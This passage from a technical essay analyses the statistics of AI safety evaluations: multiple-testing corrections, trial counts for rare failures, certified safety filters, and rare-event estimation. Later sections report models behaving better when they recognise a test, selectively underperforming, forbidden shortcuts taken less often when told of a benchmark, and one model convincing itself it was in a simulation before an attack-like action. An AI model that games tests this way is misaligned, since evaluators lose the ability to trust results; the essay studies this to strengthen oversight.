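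The "k or more" version also suggests a claim between the two extremes. A developer that can't show that all ten categories are below their thresholds might still show that at least nine are. The null hypothesis is then that the model has two or more hazards, and the evaluators can reject it if the ninth smallest p-value is at most 0.025. If nine categories have p-values that small, they must include at least one of any two hazards. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that at least one of two hazards has a p-value that small is at most 2 × 0.025, or 5%. This claim is useful for comparing models but less useful for choosing safeguards, because it doesn't identify the category that may be hazardous.

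### Being 95% sure of each category

Suppose that experts conclude from the test results that each of the ten categories is 95% likely to be safe. If their doubts about the categories are independent, the probability that all ten are safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they don't know how the doubts are related, they can only be sure that the probability is at least 50%, because ten doubts of 5% can add up to 50%. This appears to contradict the intersection-union test, which combines ten tests at the 5% level into a joint claim at the 5% level.

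The two calculations are consistent because they concern different probabilities. The significance level limits how often a model with a hazard gets the all-clear, while the experts want to know how often a model with the all-clear has a hazard.

A hypothetical population of a million models shows how much a single claim about all categories can differ from a separate verdict for each. Each category of each model has an independent 50% chance of containing a hazard. A safe category passes its test 95% of the time and a hazardous one 5% of the time, so a category that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

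| | Number of models | Get the all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in all ten categories | 977 | 585 |
| Exactly one hazard | 9,766 | 308 |
| Two or more hazards | 989,258 | 84 |

Only 392 of the roughly 999,023 hazardous models get the all-clear, or 0.04%. Even among models with a single hazard the figure is 3.2%, which is within the test's 5% limit. But 40% of the 977 models that get the all-clear contain a hazard, because hazardous models vastly outnumber safe ones in this population. If the prior chance of a hazard were 10% per category instead of 50%, a model with the all-clear would be 94% likely to be safe.

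A developer should therefore not turn "95% sure of each category" into "95% sure that the model is safe in every category". Bonferroni's arithmetic applies to beliefs as it does to tests, so the experts can be 95% sure of all ten categories, whatever the dependence between them, only if their doubts add up to no more than 5%, for example 0.5% in each category.

They could also calculate the joint probability directly. Thompson, Forbes and colleagues (2023) do this in *Familial inference* for a different kind of joint claim. Scientists often ask whether a typical value differs from some figure without saying whether they mean the average or the median. Thompson and colleagues test a family of such measures and accept that the typical value differs only if there is a more than 95% probability that every measure in the family differs from the figure. They derive this threshold by assigning a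 loss of 20 units to accepting a false hypothesis and a loss of one unit to leaving the question open, so accepting is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is below one in twenty.

In one of their examples, they test whether mammals spend as much time asleep as awake. A test of the average finds no significant difference (p = 0.698), but a test of the median finds one (p = 0.028). The family test gives a 63% probability that at least one measure shows no difference. Since neither hypothesis reaches 95%, the verdict is "indeterminate".

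### Three verdicts

A published list would be more informative if it also had an "undetermined" verdict. Evaluators could run a detection test and a clearance test on the same results for each category, then mark it "hazard shown", "safety shown" or "undetermined". With ten categories that makes 20 tests. Bonferroni's correction for 20 tests divides α by 20, which may be stricter than necessary here.

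Dividing the 5% error rate by ten is enough, even though there are 20 null hypotheses. The hazard in each category is either present or absent, so exactly one of that category's two null hypotheses is true. Ten of the 20 are therefore always true, and testing each at 0.5% keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting any of them to at most 5%. Koldanov and Koldanov (2025), in *Simultaneous testing of hypotheses and alternatives*, prove that this kind of procedure has strong control, which here limits the chance of making any false alarm or false clearance.

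For 25 tasks and a 20% threshold, the rule in each of the ten categories is:

| Successes out of 25 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | Safety shown |
| 1 to 11 | Undetermined |
| 12 or more | Hazard shown |

Koldanov and Koldanov also show that closed testing does not improve on a fixed cutoff when every combination of true and false hypotheses is possible, as it is for risk categories. The justification for loosening the cutoff in Holm's procedure does not apply here, because rejecting "the hazard is present" in one category means accepting "the hazard is absent", which still leaves ten true null hypotheses.

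The procedure doesn't limit the number of undetermined verdicts, which can be large. Koldanov and Koldanov calculate the expected total penalty when wrong verdicts carry one penalty and undetermined verdicts a smaller one. They find that the part of this total not controlled by the error rate comes from the expected number of undetermined verdicts. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 2% in six categories and 40% in the other four. With 25 tasks in each category, the evaluators would on average leave more than five of the ten undetermined, including about three of the four real hazards. A two-way report of the same tests would conceal this poor result by counting every undetermined category as either "no hazard found" or "not cleared".

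The joint claim can also have three verdicts. The evaluators can declare the model safe in every category if no category has more than one success. Every test has to pass for this verdict, so none needs a correction. To declare that the model has a hazard somewhere, they need at least 12 successes in some category, because any one of the ten tests could lead to that verdict. If the highest count in any category is from 2 to 11, the joint claim is undetermined.

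### Why an average cannot replace the joint claim

A single average over all the tests is simpler to publish than ten verdicts, but it can hide a hazard. Suppose evaluators run an AI agent the same number of times in each of 25 scenarios and find that it cheats in 0.8% of all runs. The agent might cheat 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. Even an agent that cheats in every run of one scenario and never elsewhere would average only 4%.

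These are extreme possibilities, but a reader who has only the average cannot rule them out. If every scenario has the same number of runs, the highest rate can be up to 25 times the average. A developer would therefore need to show that the average is below 0.04% to establish from the average alone that every scenario is below a 1% threshold.

An average can also rank models in the wrong order. A model that cheats 1% of the time in each of 25 scenarios has a worse average than one that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24, but only the second would fail a 5% threshold in any scenario. Schultzberg and colleagues note that some technology companies judge experiments by a single combined score, which typically trades off one outcome against another. Trading minutes of music against minutes of podcasts may be reasonable, but a combined score is a bad way to judge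 dangerous abilities, because a model's inability to help with chemical weapons doesn't protect the victims of a cyberattack.

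## How much testing a guarantee in every category needs

A model can have a low average failure rate and still be unsafe in one category, so evaluators who want to declare it safe in every category have to run enough trials in each one. The number of trials depends mostly on how rare failures have to be, and much less on the number of categories. If the tests' assumptions hold, a few thousand trials can be enough to declare every category safe at a threshold of 1 in 100. A threshold of one in a million takes millions of trials per category, which is feasible for short chat replies but not for most other tests.

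### Rare failures cost more than extra categories

In the simplest clearance test, the model passes a category only if it never fails in n independent trials. For a joint all-clear at the 5% level and a threshold failure rate of r*, the evaluators need about 3/r* trials in each category. For a list of separate verdicts on m categories, Bonferroni's correction raises the number to about

n = ln(m/0.05) / r*.

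With ten categories, the numbers are:

| Threshold | Clean trials per category, joint all-clear | Clean trials per category, list of ten verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 528 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 52,981 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 5.3 million |

Bonferroni's correction for ten categories multiplies the number of trials needed in each one by less than 1.8, while making the threshold ten times lower multiplies it by ten. The number of trials per category grows with the logarithm of m, so 1,000 categories would need only 986 clean trials each at the 1-in-100 threshold. The total still grows because every new category needs its own trials.

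Very low thresholds matter for models that many people use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one reply in a million were harmful, that would be about 2,500 harmful replies daily. A large developer could probably generate three million test replies, since that is less than two minutes of such traffic. But if each trial is an AI agent working for several hours, or a volunteer attempting a laboratory procedure with the model's help, evaluators may struggle to run even 299 trials.

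### How safe a model has to be to pass

A zero-failure test can reject models whose failure rates are well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a model fails 0.1% of the time in each of ten categories. With 299 trials per category, it must complete 2,990 trials without a failure to pass all ten, and the chance of that is 0.999^2990, or about 5%. For an 80% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 13,400 in every category, which is 1/134 of the threshold.

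Evaluators can avoid most of these rejections by planning more trials and allowing a few failures. Each design below keeps the chance of a false all-clear at or below 5% for a 1% threshold. The last two columns are for the model that fails 0.1% of the time.

| Failures allowed per category | Trials per category | Chance of passing one category | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 5% |
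| 1 | 473 | 92% | 42% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 77% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 92% |

Slightly more than doubling the number of trials raises this model's chance of an all-clear from 5% to 77%. A model with a failure rate closer to the threshold needs many more trials. If it fails 0.5% of the time in every category, the evaluators have to run about 4,000 trials and allow up to 29 failures in each category to give it an 80% chance of passing them all.

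Allowing failures makes sense when a failure is a harmful answer that the evaluators can read and delete, but less so when it is an agent breaking out of its test environment. A single breakout should stop the test and start an investigation, even if the plan allowed two.

The designs in the table also require evaluators to fix the number of trials beforehand, but a betting test does not. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses such tests to certify the output of language models. In a betting test, the evaluators start with an imaginary $1 and bet on every trial that the failure rate is below 1%. With a constant bet size of 0.5, a clean trial multiplies their money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 1.005, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.505. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, they can't expect to make money, and the chance that they ever reach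 $20 is at most 1 in 20, so they can clear the category as soon as they reach $20.

With this bet size, the evaluators reach that point after 601 trials with no failures or 739 trials with one failure. The fixed designs need only 299 and 473 trials, respectively. The extra trials allow the evaluators to look at the results whenever they like and to continue testing after a disappointing start.

### Trials that count for less than one

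All these numbers assume independent trials. The correction for several versions of the same request, which cut 300 prompts to the equivalent of 88 in an earlier example, divides the number of prompts by

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the evaluators need about 1,020 prompts to match 299 independent ones.

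Adding more versions to the same groups soon stops helping. Under this formula, twelve groups with a correlation of 0.1 never carry more information than 120 independent prompts, however many versions the evaluators write. To get past that limit, they need new kinds of request. Running each prompt many times also soon stops helping, because it shows how much the model's answers to that prompt vary but not how it would answer a different one.

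Evaluators also lose information when they use another AI model to judge thousands of answers. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that ordinary tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge's agreement with human raters was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people label a small random sample, using it to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the analysis for that bias.

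A judge that misses failures makes a zero-failure test too easy to pass. If the judge catches 80% of failures, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has a recorded rate of 0.8%, and the evaluators need 373 clean trials instead of 299. If it catches half, they need 598. This correction requires knowing how often the judge misses failures, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen human labels when failures are rare. The evaluators would do better to test the judge on a separate set of known failures.

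### Choosing a safety filter with a guarantee

Developers usually release a model with filters around it and have to decide how strict to make those filters. If they try many settings on the same test data and keep the one that looks best, they may pick a setting that did well only by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a multiple-testing problem. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its failure rate is above the limit, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the setting.

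The procedure has strong control over the family of settings. This means that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every certified setting has a true failure rate within the limit. The developer can therefore look at the results before choosing the most useful certified setting. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the test cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, but nothing about how the model works. The guarantee holds for finite samples, not just in the limit of very large ones.

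If the settings have a natural order, evaluators don't have to divide the 5% among them. They decide on the order in advance, test each setting at the full 5%, and stop at the first one that fails. To certify any bad setting, they must first certify the earliest bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The method also works for several risks at once. For each setting, evaluators calculate a p-value for every risk and keep the largest. This is the intersection-union test from the previous section, so they don't need to correct for the number of risks either. Suppose a developer has four filter settings and ten risk categories. The largest p-values for the settings, from strictest to loosest, are 0.01, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.04. The evaluators certify the two strictest settings as safe in all ten categories. They stop at the third, so they can't certify the fourth, even though it would have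 passed on its own.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on tasks in computer vision and medicine. In one experiment, an image classifier could reject no more than 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar and leave the correct label out of its answer no more than 1% of the time. They allowed a 10% chance of breaking either limit. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen settings broke a limit 10% of the time, the most allowed, so the procedure was no stricter than necessary.

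Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply the same idea to language models. In their system, a separate classifier called a guardrail model checks each claim as the language model writes it. If the claim looks unsafe, the system deletes it and tries again. They calculate an upper limit on the risk of a given setting, which holds with a chosen probability, and use Bonferroni's correction to certify a set of settings. (Their proof treats the tests of different settings as independent, although the tests share data. Bonferroni's argument doesn't need independence, so the conclusion stands.)

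The tests used two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open language model, and two public sets of harmful requests, with text added to get around the model's safety training. The average risk stayed below the 10% limit in every setting evaluated.

This is a much weaker result than "certified safe" suggests. A 10% limit is loose, since 29 clean trials would clear a category at that threshold. The certified "risk" is also the guardrail model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be unsafe. If the guardrail misses some kind of dangerous answer, it will neither delete such answers nor count them. The multiplicity correction covers the filter settings but not the kinds of harm. The score combines violence, hate and all other kinds of harm into one number, so a setting could pass on average and still exceed the limit in one category.

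With either method, evaluators certify a measured failure rate on cases like those in their test data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier, and that unfamiliar requests or new attacks may undermine the guarantee.

### Guarantees about the average

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets several filters one after another and guarantees that the expected loss for each stays within its own limit. It does not test null hypotheses or control the familywise error rate. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the test cases and the next real case is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

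Expected risk is an average over all the data sets the developer might have used to set the filters. Suppose a developer resets its filters for each release, and a category has no failures in 90% of releases and a 10% failure rate in the other 10%. Its expected failure rate is 1%, which meets a 1% limit on expected risk. If ten categories behave like this independently, about 65% of releases will have at least one category with a failure rate ten times the limit.

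Learn then Test at the 5% level would not permit this, because one release in ten breaks the limit in each category. But it doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5% of cases can be. For a harm that causes small, steady losses, such as rude answers, the average may matter most. A developer that claims its current model is safe in every category needs the high-probability guarantee.

The experiment in *MultiRisk* used 500 prompts to set three filters for a small language model and 500 more to test them. One filter screened for content about violent crime, weapons or self-harm, another for non-violent crime, defamation or privacy violations, and the third for signs that the model was unsure of its answer. All three losses were close to their limits. The method's average loss on answers that passed the filters was also lower than that of Learn then Test with Bonferroni's correction. That comparison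 covered only averages, so it didn't account for the extra protection that Learn then Test provides.

The budgets in Joshi and colleagues' method limit the unhelpfulness caused by refusals, not the rate of harmful answers. In their formula, a filter adds to its "risk" only when it blocks an answer, and the amount added is the unhelpfulness of refusing. A filter that never blocked anything would therefore have zero risk. Someone who read only that the method controls "two safety risks" might think the budgets limit the rate of harmful answers.

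### Certifying many groups at once

Even within one risk category, a low overall failure rate can hide a high one for some group of requests, such as those in a particular language. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a way to certify many overlapping groups together. The auditor starts with cases that were drawn independently from one population and that the developer did not use for training. The auditor then draws a new sample of the same size from these cases, with replacement, and records the largest gap between any group's new failure rate and its original one, after adjusting for the size of the group. The auditor repeats this resampling, called the bootstrap, many times and uses the 95th percentile of the gaps to set a margin of error that covers every group at once.

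To certify a group, the auditor must reject the hypothesis that the model performs worse than some tolerated level in that group. The margin gives only approximate strong control across all groups. The chance of any error approaches 5% as the sample grows, but there is no exact guarantee for a small sample.

In one example, Cherian and Candès examined a method that predicts a range of values and aims to include the true value 90% of the time. They grouped the inputs into 1,275 overlapping intervals. From 4,000 data points, they concluded with 95% confidence that the range included the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2. Bonferroni's correction for 1,275 groups would raise the usual cutoff from 1.645 to about 3.95 standard errors. The bootstrap can give a smaller cutoff because it accounts for the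 correlation between errors in the estimates for overlapping groups.

They also audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, among 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. Here they controlled only the false discovery rate, at 10%, because they consider wrongly flagging a fair result less serious than wrongly certifying an unfair one. AI evaluators could likewise use strong control when declaring a category safe and a looser standard when flagging one as unsafe.

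However, the bootstrap works poorly for rare catastrophes. If 299 trials contain no failures, every bootstrap sample drawn from them also contains none, and the margin of error is zero. For the same data, the exact formula for zero failures gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate.

### When no filter setting can pass

A developer may have plenty of data and a valid method and still be unable to certify anything, because the model fails too often. Kotte calculated how many answers a filter must withhold in that case. If the model's failure rate is μ and the limit is r*, the share is at least

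(μ − r*) / (1 − r*).

Suppose a model gets 24% of its answers wrong and the limit is 10%. Even a perfect filter, which withholds only wrong answers, has to withhold 15.6% of all answers before the error rate among the rest falls to 10%. A real filter will withhold some correct answers too.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, using six open models and error limits of 20% or less. The tasks were extracting information from text, answering factual questions and classifying inputs. Kotte could certify between 51 and 80 combinations (7% to 11%), depending on the statistical test. The betting test certified the most, including 72 of the 88 combinations where errors varied little from one answer to the next, but only 8 of the other 628.

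The certificates themselves were reliable. In the main experiment, none of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on new data from the same source. (When Kotte used thresholds set on one dataset to filter answers on another, 14 of 16 runs exceeded the limit.)

None of these tasks involved dangerous capabilities, and average error rates on the datasets ranged from 3% to 80%, so the 7% to 11% is not an estimate of how many safety claims developers could certify. A model that rarely gives harmful answers may have no trouble with Kotte's formula, and the number of trials will then be the main obstacle. But if a model gives harmful answers to half of all skilled attacks, more testing will not help, and the developer has to improve the model or accept many more refusals.

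### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Evaluators need the three million trials for a one-in-a-million threshold if they sample the model's answers as it normally produces them. Researchers have recently found ways to make rare failures appear more often and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this.

One approach is importance sampling. Evaluators alter the model so that it fails more often, and weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model fails once in a million answers, and the altered version is 100,000 times as likely to produce each failing answer. The altered model fails 10% of the time. If 100 answers contain ten failures, each failure has a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimate is 10/100 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about ten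 million answers to show ten failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to create such unsafe versions by changing the model's internal activity while it writes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method made sampling 10 to 20 times more efficient for harmful outputs with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method first needs some examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if the failure is very rare.

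Yang and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the model's weights to make the event more likely, using a signal that is informative even before any failure has occurred. They tested the method on two small models and more than 300 artificial events whose true probabilities they could establish separately. For events that depended on whether certain words or word fragments appeared, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. On the smaller model, they needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. For the rarest events, on average 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

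Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and shift sampling towards suspicious answers while it writes. Suppose they start 100 answers, each with a weight of 1/100. Partway through, the model's internal activity suggests that two of them are heading towards a harmful result. They continue 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 drawn from the other 98, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its original total. Each copy from the suspicious group then has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five of these copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated probability of harm is 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that such estimates are correct on average for any number of samples, even if the internal signals are misleading, although poor signals make the estimates less precise.

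All three methods estimate the chance of failure for one prompt at a time. To clear a risk category, evaluators would have to repeat the estimate over a representative set of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out that overestimates and underestimates have different consequences, since a low estimate can miss a real failure while a high one causes a false alarm.

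Low estimates are the bigger worry for a safety claim. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, and the altered version produces only one of them more often. If the other accounts for 90% of the risk, almost every run will give an estimate about ten times too low. The estimates are still correct on average, but only because a very rare run would include the other failure and give an enormous estimate. Evaluators still need about three million samples to rule out a one-in-a-million failure that the altered model is no more likely to produce.

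An estimate that is correct on average and never negative gives a guaranteed lower limit on the true probability. The chance that the estimate is at least 20 times the true probability is at most 1 in 20, so if one run gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true probability is above 1 in 200,000. An estimate of zero gives no corresponding upper limit. These methods can therefore already show with little computation that a model has a rare hazard, but they cannot yet replace the millions of trials needed to clear a model.

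## When one hazard undermines the other tests, or is not on the list

More trials make a clearance test more precise, but they can't correct for a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. That tendency can distort the results in several risk categories at once. Strong familywise error control does not protect against this, or against a hazard in a category that nobody tested.

### What strong control takes for granted

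Bonferroni's proof works only if no category with a true null hypothesis has a chance of false rejection above the cutoff. If pᵢ is the p-value for category i, then

P(pᵢ ≤ u) ≤ u

has to hold for every cutoff u whenever the null hypothesis for category i is true, whatever the model is like in the other categories. Holm's procedure and the intersection-union test rely on the same condition.

Some less strict procedures need more than this. When tests overlap, Bonferroni's cutoff is lower than it has to be, and in 1993 the statisticians Westfall and Young showed how to find a higher one by resampling the data. Gutknecht and Wibral (2023), in *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction*, describe the method for comparing brain networks. AI evaluators could use it to find out in which of ten categories a new model differs from its predecessor:

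1. They assume that the models do not differ in any category, so it makes no difference which model gave which answers.
2. They shuffle the models' names among the answers, calculate the ten p-values again and note the smallest.
3. After thousands of shuffles, they choose a cutoff that the smallest p-value met in only 5% of them.

The method always gives weak control, because the evaluators derive the cutoff assuming every null hypothesis is true. For strong control, Westfall and Young relied on a condition called subset pivotality. It requires that, for any set of true null hypotheses, the joint distribution of their test statistics be the same whether the remaining null hypotheses are true or false.

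The condition holds for normally distributed scores if a hazard changes only the average score in its own category. *Interpretable High-Dimensional Inference Via Score Projection with an Application in Neuroimaging* (2017) explains that changing these averages does not affect how the scores vary together. The condition fails for tests of correlation, according to *Multiple Testing and Error Control in Gaussian Graphical Model Selection*. Suppose researchers measure three quantities, A, B and C, and test whether each pair is uncorrelated. Even if A is uncorrelated with both B and C, its estimated correlations with them will tend to rise and fall together if B and C are correlated, but not if B and C are unrelated.

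In an extreme, invented case, evaluators run detection tests in ten categories and set the cutoff from many rounds of testing on harmless models. The ten results always move together in those rounds, so the tests amount to a single test, and a cutoff of 5% for each seems to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The evaluators then test a model that has a cyber hazard, and its results in the other nine categories happen to be independent of each other. Each of the nine still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one is 37%. Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.5% would have kept that chance below 5%, because each p-value is still valid on its own.

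*Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (2007) notes that subset pivotality does not hold in general, and uses resampling schemes that do not require it. Evaluators with ten categories can simply use Holm's procedure instead.

### When a model behaves differently in tests

A model that behaves differently in tests than in deployment can violate even the weaker condition that Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures require. This is an inference from the definitions, not a result that Westfall, Young or the later statisticians published.

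Under the condition, a model with a biology hazard passes the biological weapons clearance test at most 5% of the time, whatever other hazards it has. Suppose the evaluators checked this on an older model with the dangerous ability, and it failed the test 95% of the time. The new model has the same ability and also a loss-of-control hazard, a disposition to behave differently when it recognises a test. Because of that disposition, it passes the biology test 60% of the time. The biology p-value is therefore valid only for models without the disposition.

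The disposition may also distort the test meant to find it. The table assumes that the model has both hazards, is safe in the other eight categories, and always passes the tests for those eight. A distorted test misses its hazard with probability 0.6, while a valid test misses it with probability 0.05.

| The two tests | Biology wrongly cleared | False joint all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Both valid, misses independent | 5% | 0.25% |
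| Only the biology test distorted, misses independent | 60% | 3% |
| Both distorted, misses independent | 60% | 36% |
| Both distorted, misses always coincide | 60% | 60% |

If both tests are distorted and their misses are independent, the probability of a false all-clear is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, although the intersection-union test is meant to keep it to at most 0.05. If the model recognises either the whole round of testing or none of it, the misses coincide and the probability rises to 0.6. If the developer publishes separate verdicts instead, independent misses would make at least one of them false 84% of the time.

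If the test for the disposition itself is valid, the chance of wrongly making the joint claim is still at most 5%, because one valid test in a hazardous category is enough to ensure that. Evaluators therefore have good reason to devote substantial resources to that test. But it does not protect the separate verdict on biology, which would still be wrong 60% of the time.

A larger test can make an unsafe model more likely to pass if the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in ordinary use but only 0.1% of the time in tests, and the threshold is 1%. It has a 74% chance of passing a test of 299 trials with no failures allowed. If the evaluators instead run 773 trials and allow three failures, so that a safe model is less likely to be rejected by chance, the unsafe model's chance of passing rises to 99%.

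The same disposition leaves the familywise guarantee intact for detection tests. A model that looks safer than it is will set off fewer false alarms, so the developer can still truthfully say it controlled the error rate, even though the tests will miss more hazards.

### How much recognising a test changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks rest on a "silent assumption" that behaviour in tests is a reliable guide to behaviour in deployment. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Only acting on it distorts the test result.

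Anthropic has published figures on how often its models act on awareness that they are being tested. In an automated audit of behaviour, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings of internal activity connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%.

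The critique's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the behaviour. Suppose an audit finds no failures, but awareness shaped 43% of the transcripts. The clean result stands if the model would have behaved just as well without awareness, but the audit has missed a 43% failure rate if the model would have misbehaved in every one of those transcripts. The true effect is presumably somewhere in between, but the 43% figure alone isn't enough to estimate it.

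An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how much recognising a test can change one behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the companion model Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The work took a couple of days, this comparison used a single environment, and the author calls the work very tentative. The model may also have suspected a test in the runs where it wasn't told of one. But a roughly fivefold change is far too large for any of the corrections discussed so far to offset.

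*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) bears most directly on whether one tendency can affect several tests. Its researchers told models they were being evaluated and measured three behaviours: distorting information, taking risky actions, and selectively underperforming. All three moved in the direction that looks safer. That would be an improvement for the first two, but the third shifted slightly towards underperformance, which could lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. The researchers would have missed this contrast if they had studied only one of the behaviours.

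Other studies found smaller effects or none. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that a model's stated awareness of a test had a limited causal effect on its behaviour in benchmarks. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose study is summarised in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.

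In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and suspicion did not systematically influence the outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably expected to follow a hazardous instruction as part of the test, and it followed the instruction.

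Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on AI and judgment, quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that the effect on Gemini "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". When Gemini took a scenario for a puzzle or a test of skill, it chose more unethical actions. A detection test could therefore raise false alarms about a model that would behave well in real use.

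The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulation, is more dangerous. A letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office quotes the company's account of a case in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that an action would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

Because the effect depends on how a model interprets the test, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends that evaluators report a separate rate for each interpretation rather than one total. Evaluators can't yet reliably measure the distortion, and the 0.6 in the example above is invented. But the evidence is strong enough that developers of leading models should have to show, rather than assume, that their tests are valid when other hazards are present.

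### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A developer might defend its other tests by showing that the model cannot deceive anyone on a scale that matters. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind, which held that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They said a model would need both the stealth of a top human and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and their evaluations indicated that Gemini was not capable enough in at least one of the two.

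Evaluators can show that a model lacks at least one of two abilities by ruling out either one, which gives them two chances to go wrong. If they tested each ability at the 5% level, a model with both could wrongly pass up to 10% of the time, so they would need Bonferroni's correction for two tests. A test of situational awareness may also be the first to become unreliable if the model has that awareness.

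Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the argument as unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for releasing its evaluations. Most of their criticisms concern the premises that connect those evaluations to safety.

Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also found weak support for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

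The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth, only access to a powerful system and a failure of the usual checks. Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage meets it, with an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone, and one valid counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

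Because an accident is not scheming, Google DeepMind could reply that its argument was only about misaligned models. The reviewers answer that a misaligned model with the same access might not need much stealth either. If so, a low stealth score is weaker evidence of safety than the company supposed.

The reviewers also questioned how long the conclusion would hold. The safety argument relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which the developer is working to increase because it is useful in a product. The reviewers recommended stating in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

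### Hazards that nobody listed

The same reviewers found that the three risk categories in Google DeepMind's framework (misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment) "do not cover the complete risk universe". They mention harm from mistakes, from several AI systems interacting, and from combinations such as a malicious user with a misaligned model. Combinations make it especially hard to draw up a complete list. Ten categories form 45 pairs, and a model could be below the threshold in both categories of a pair and still be dangerous when someone uses the two abilities together.

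No multiplicity correction covers a category outside the family, because a hazard that none of the tests can detect doesn't affect any of the p-values. In an earlier example, ten clean results from tests with 80% power made it 79% likely that none of the ten categories contained a hazard. If there is also an independent 10% chance of a hazard outside those categories, the probability that the model has no hazard anywhere falls to 71%. Clean results from perfect tests in all ten categories would raise it only to 90%.

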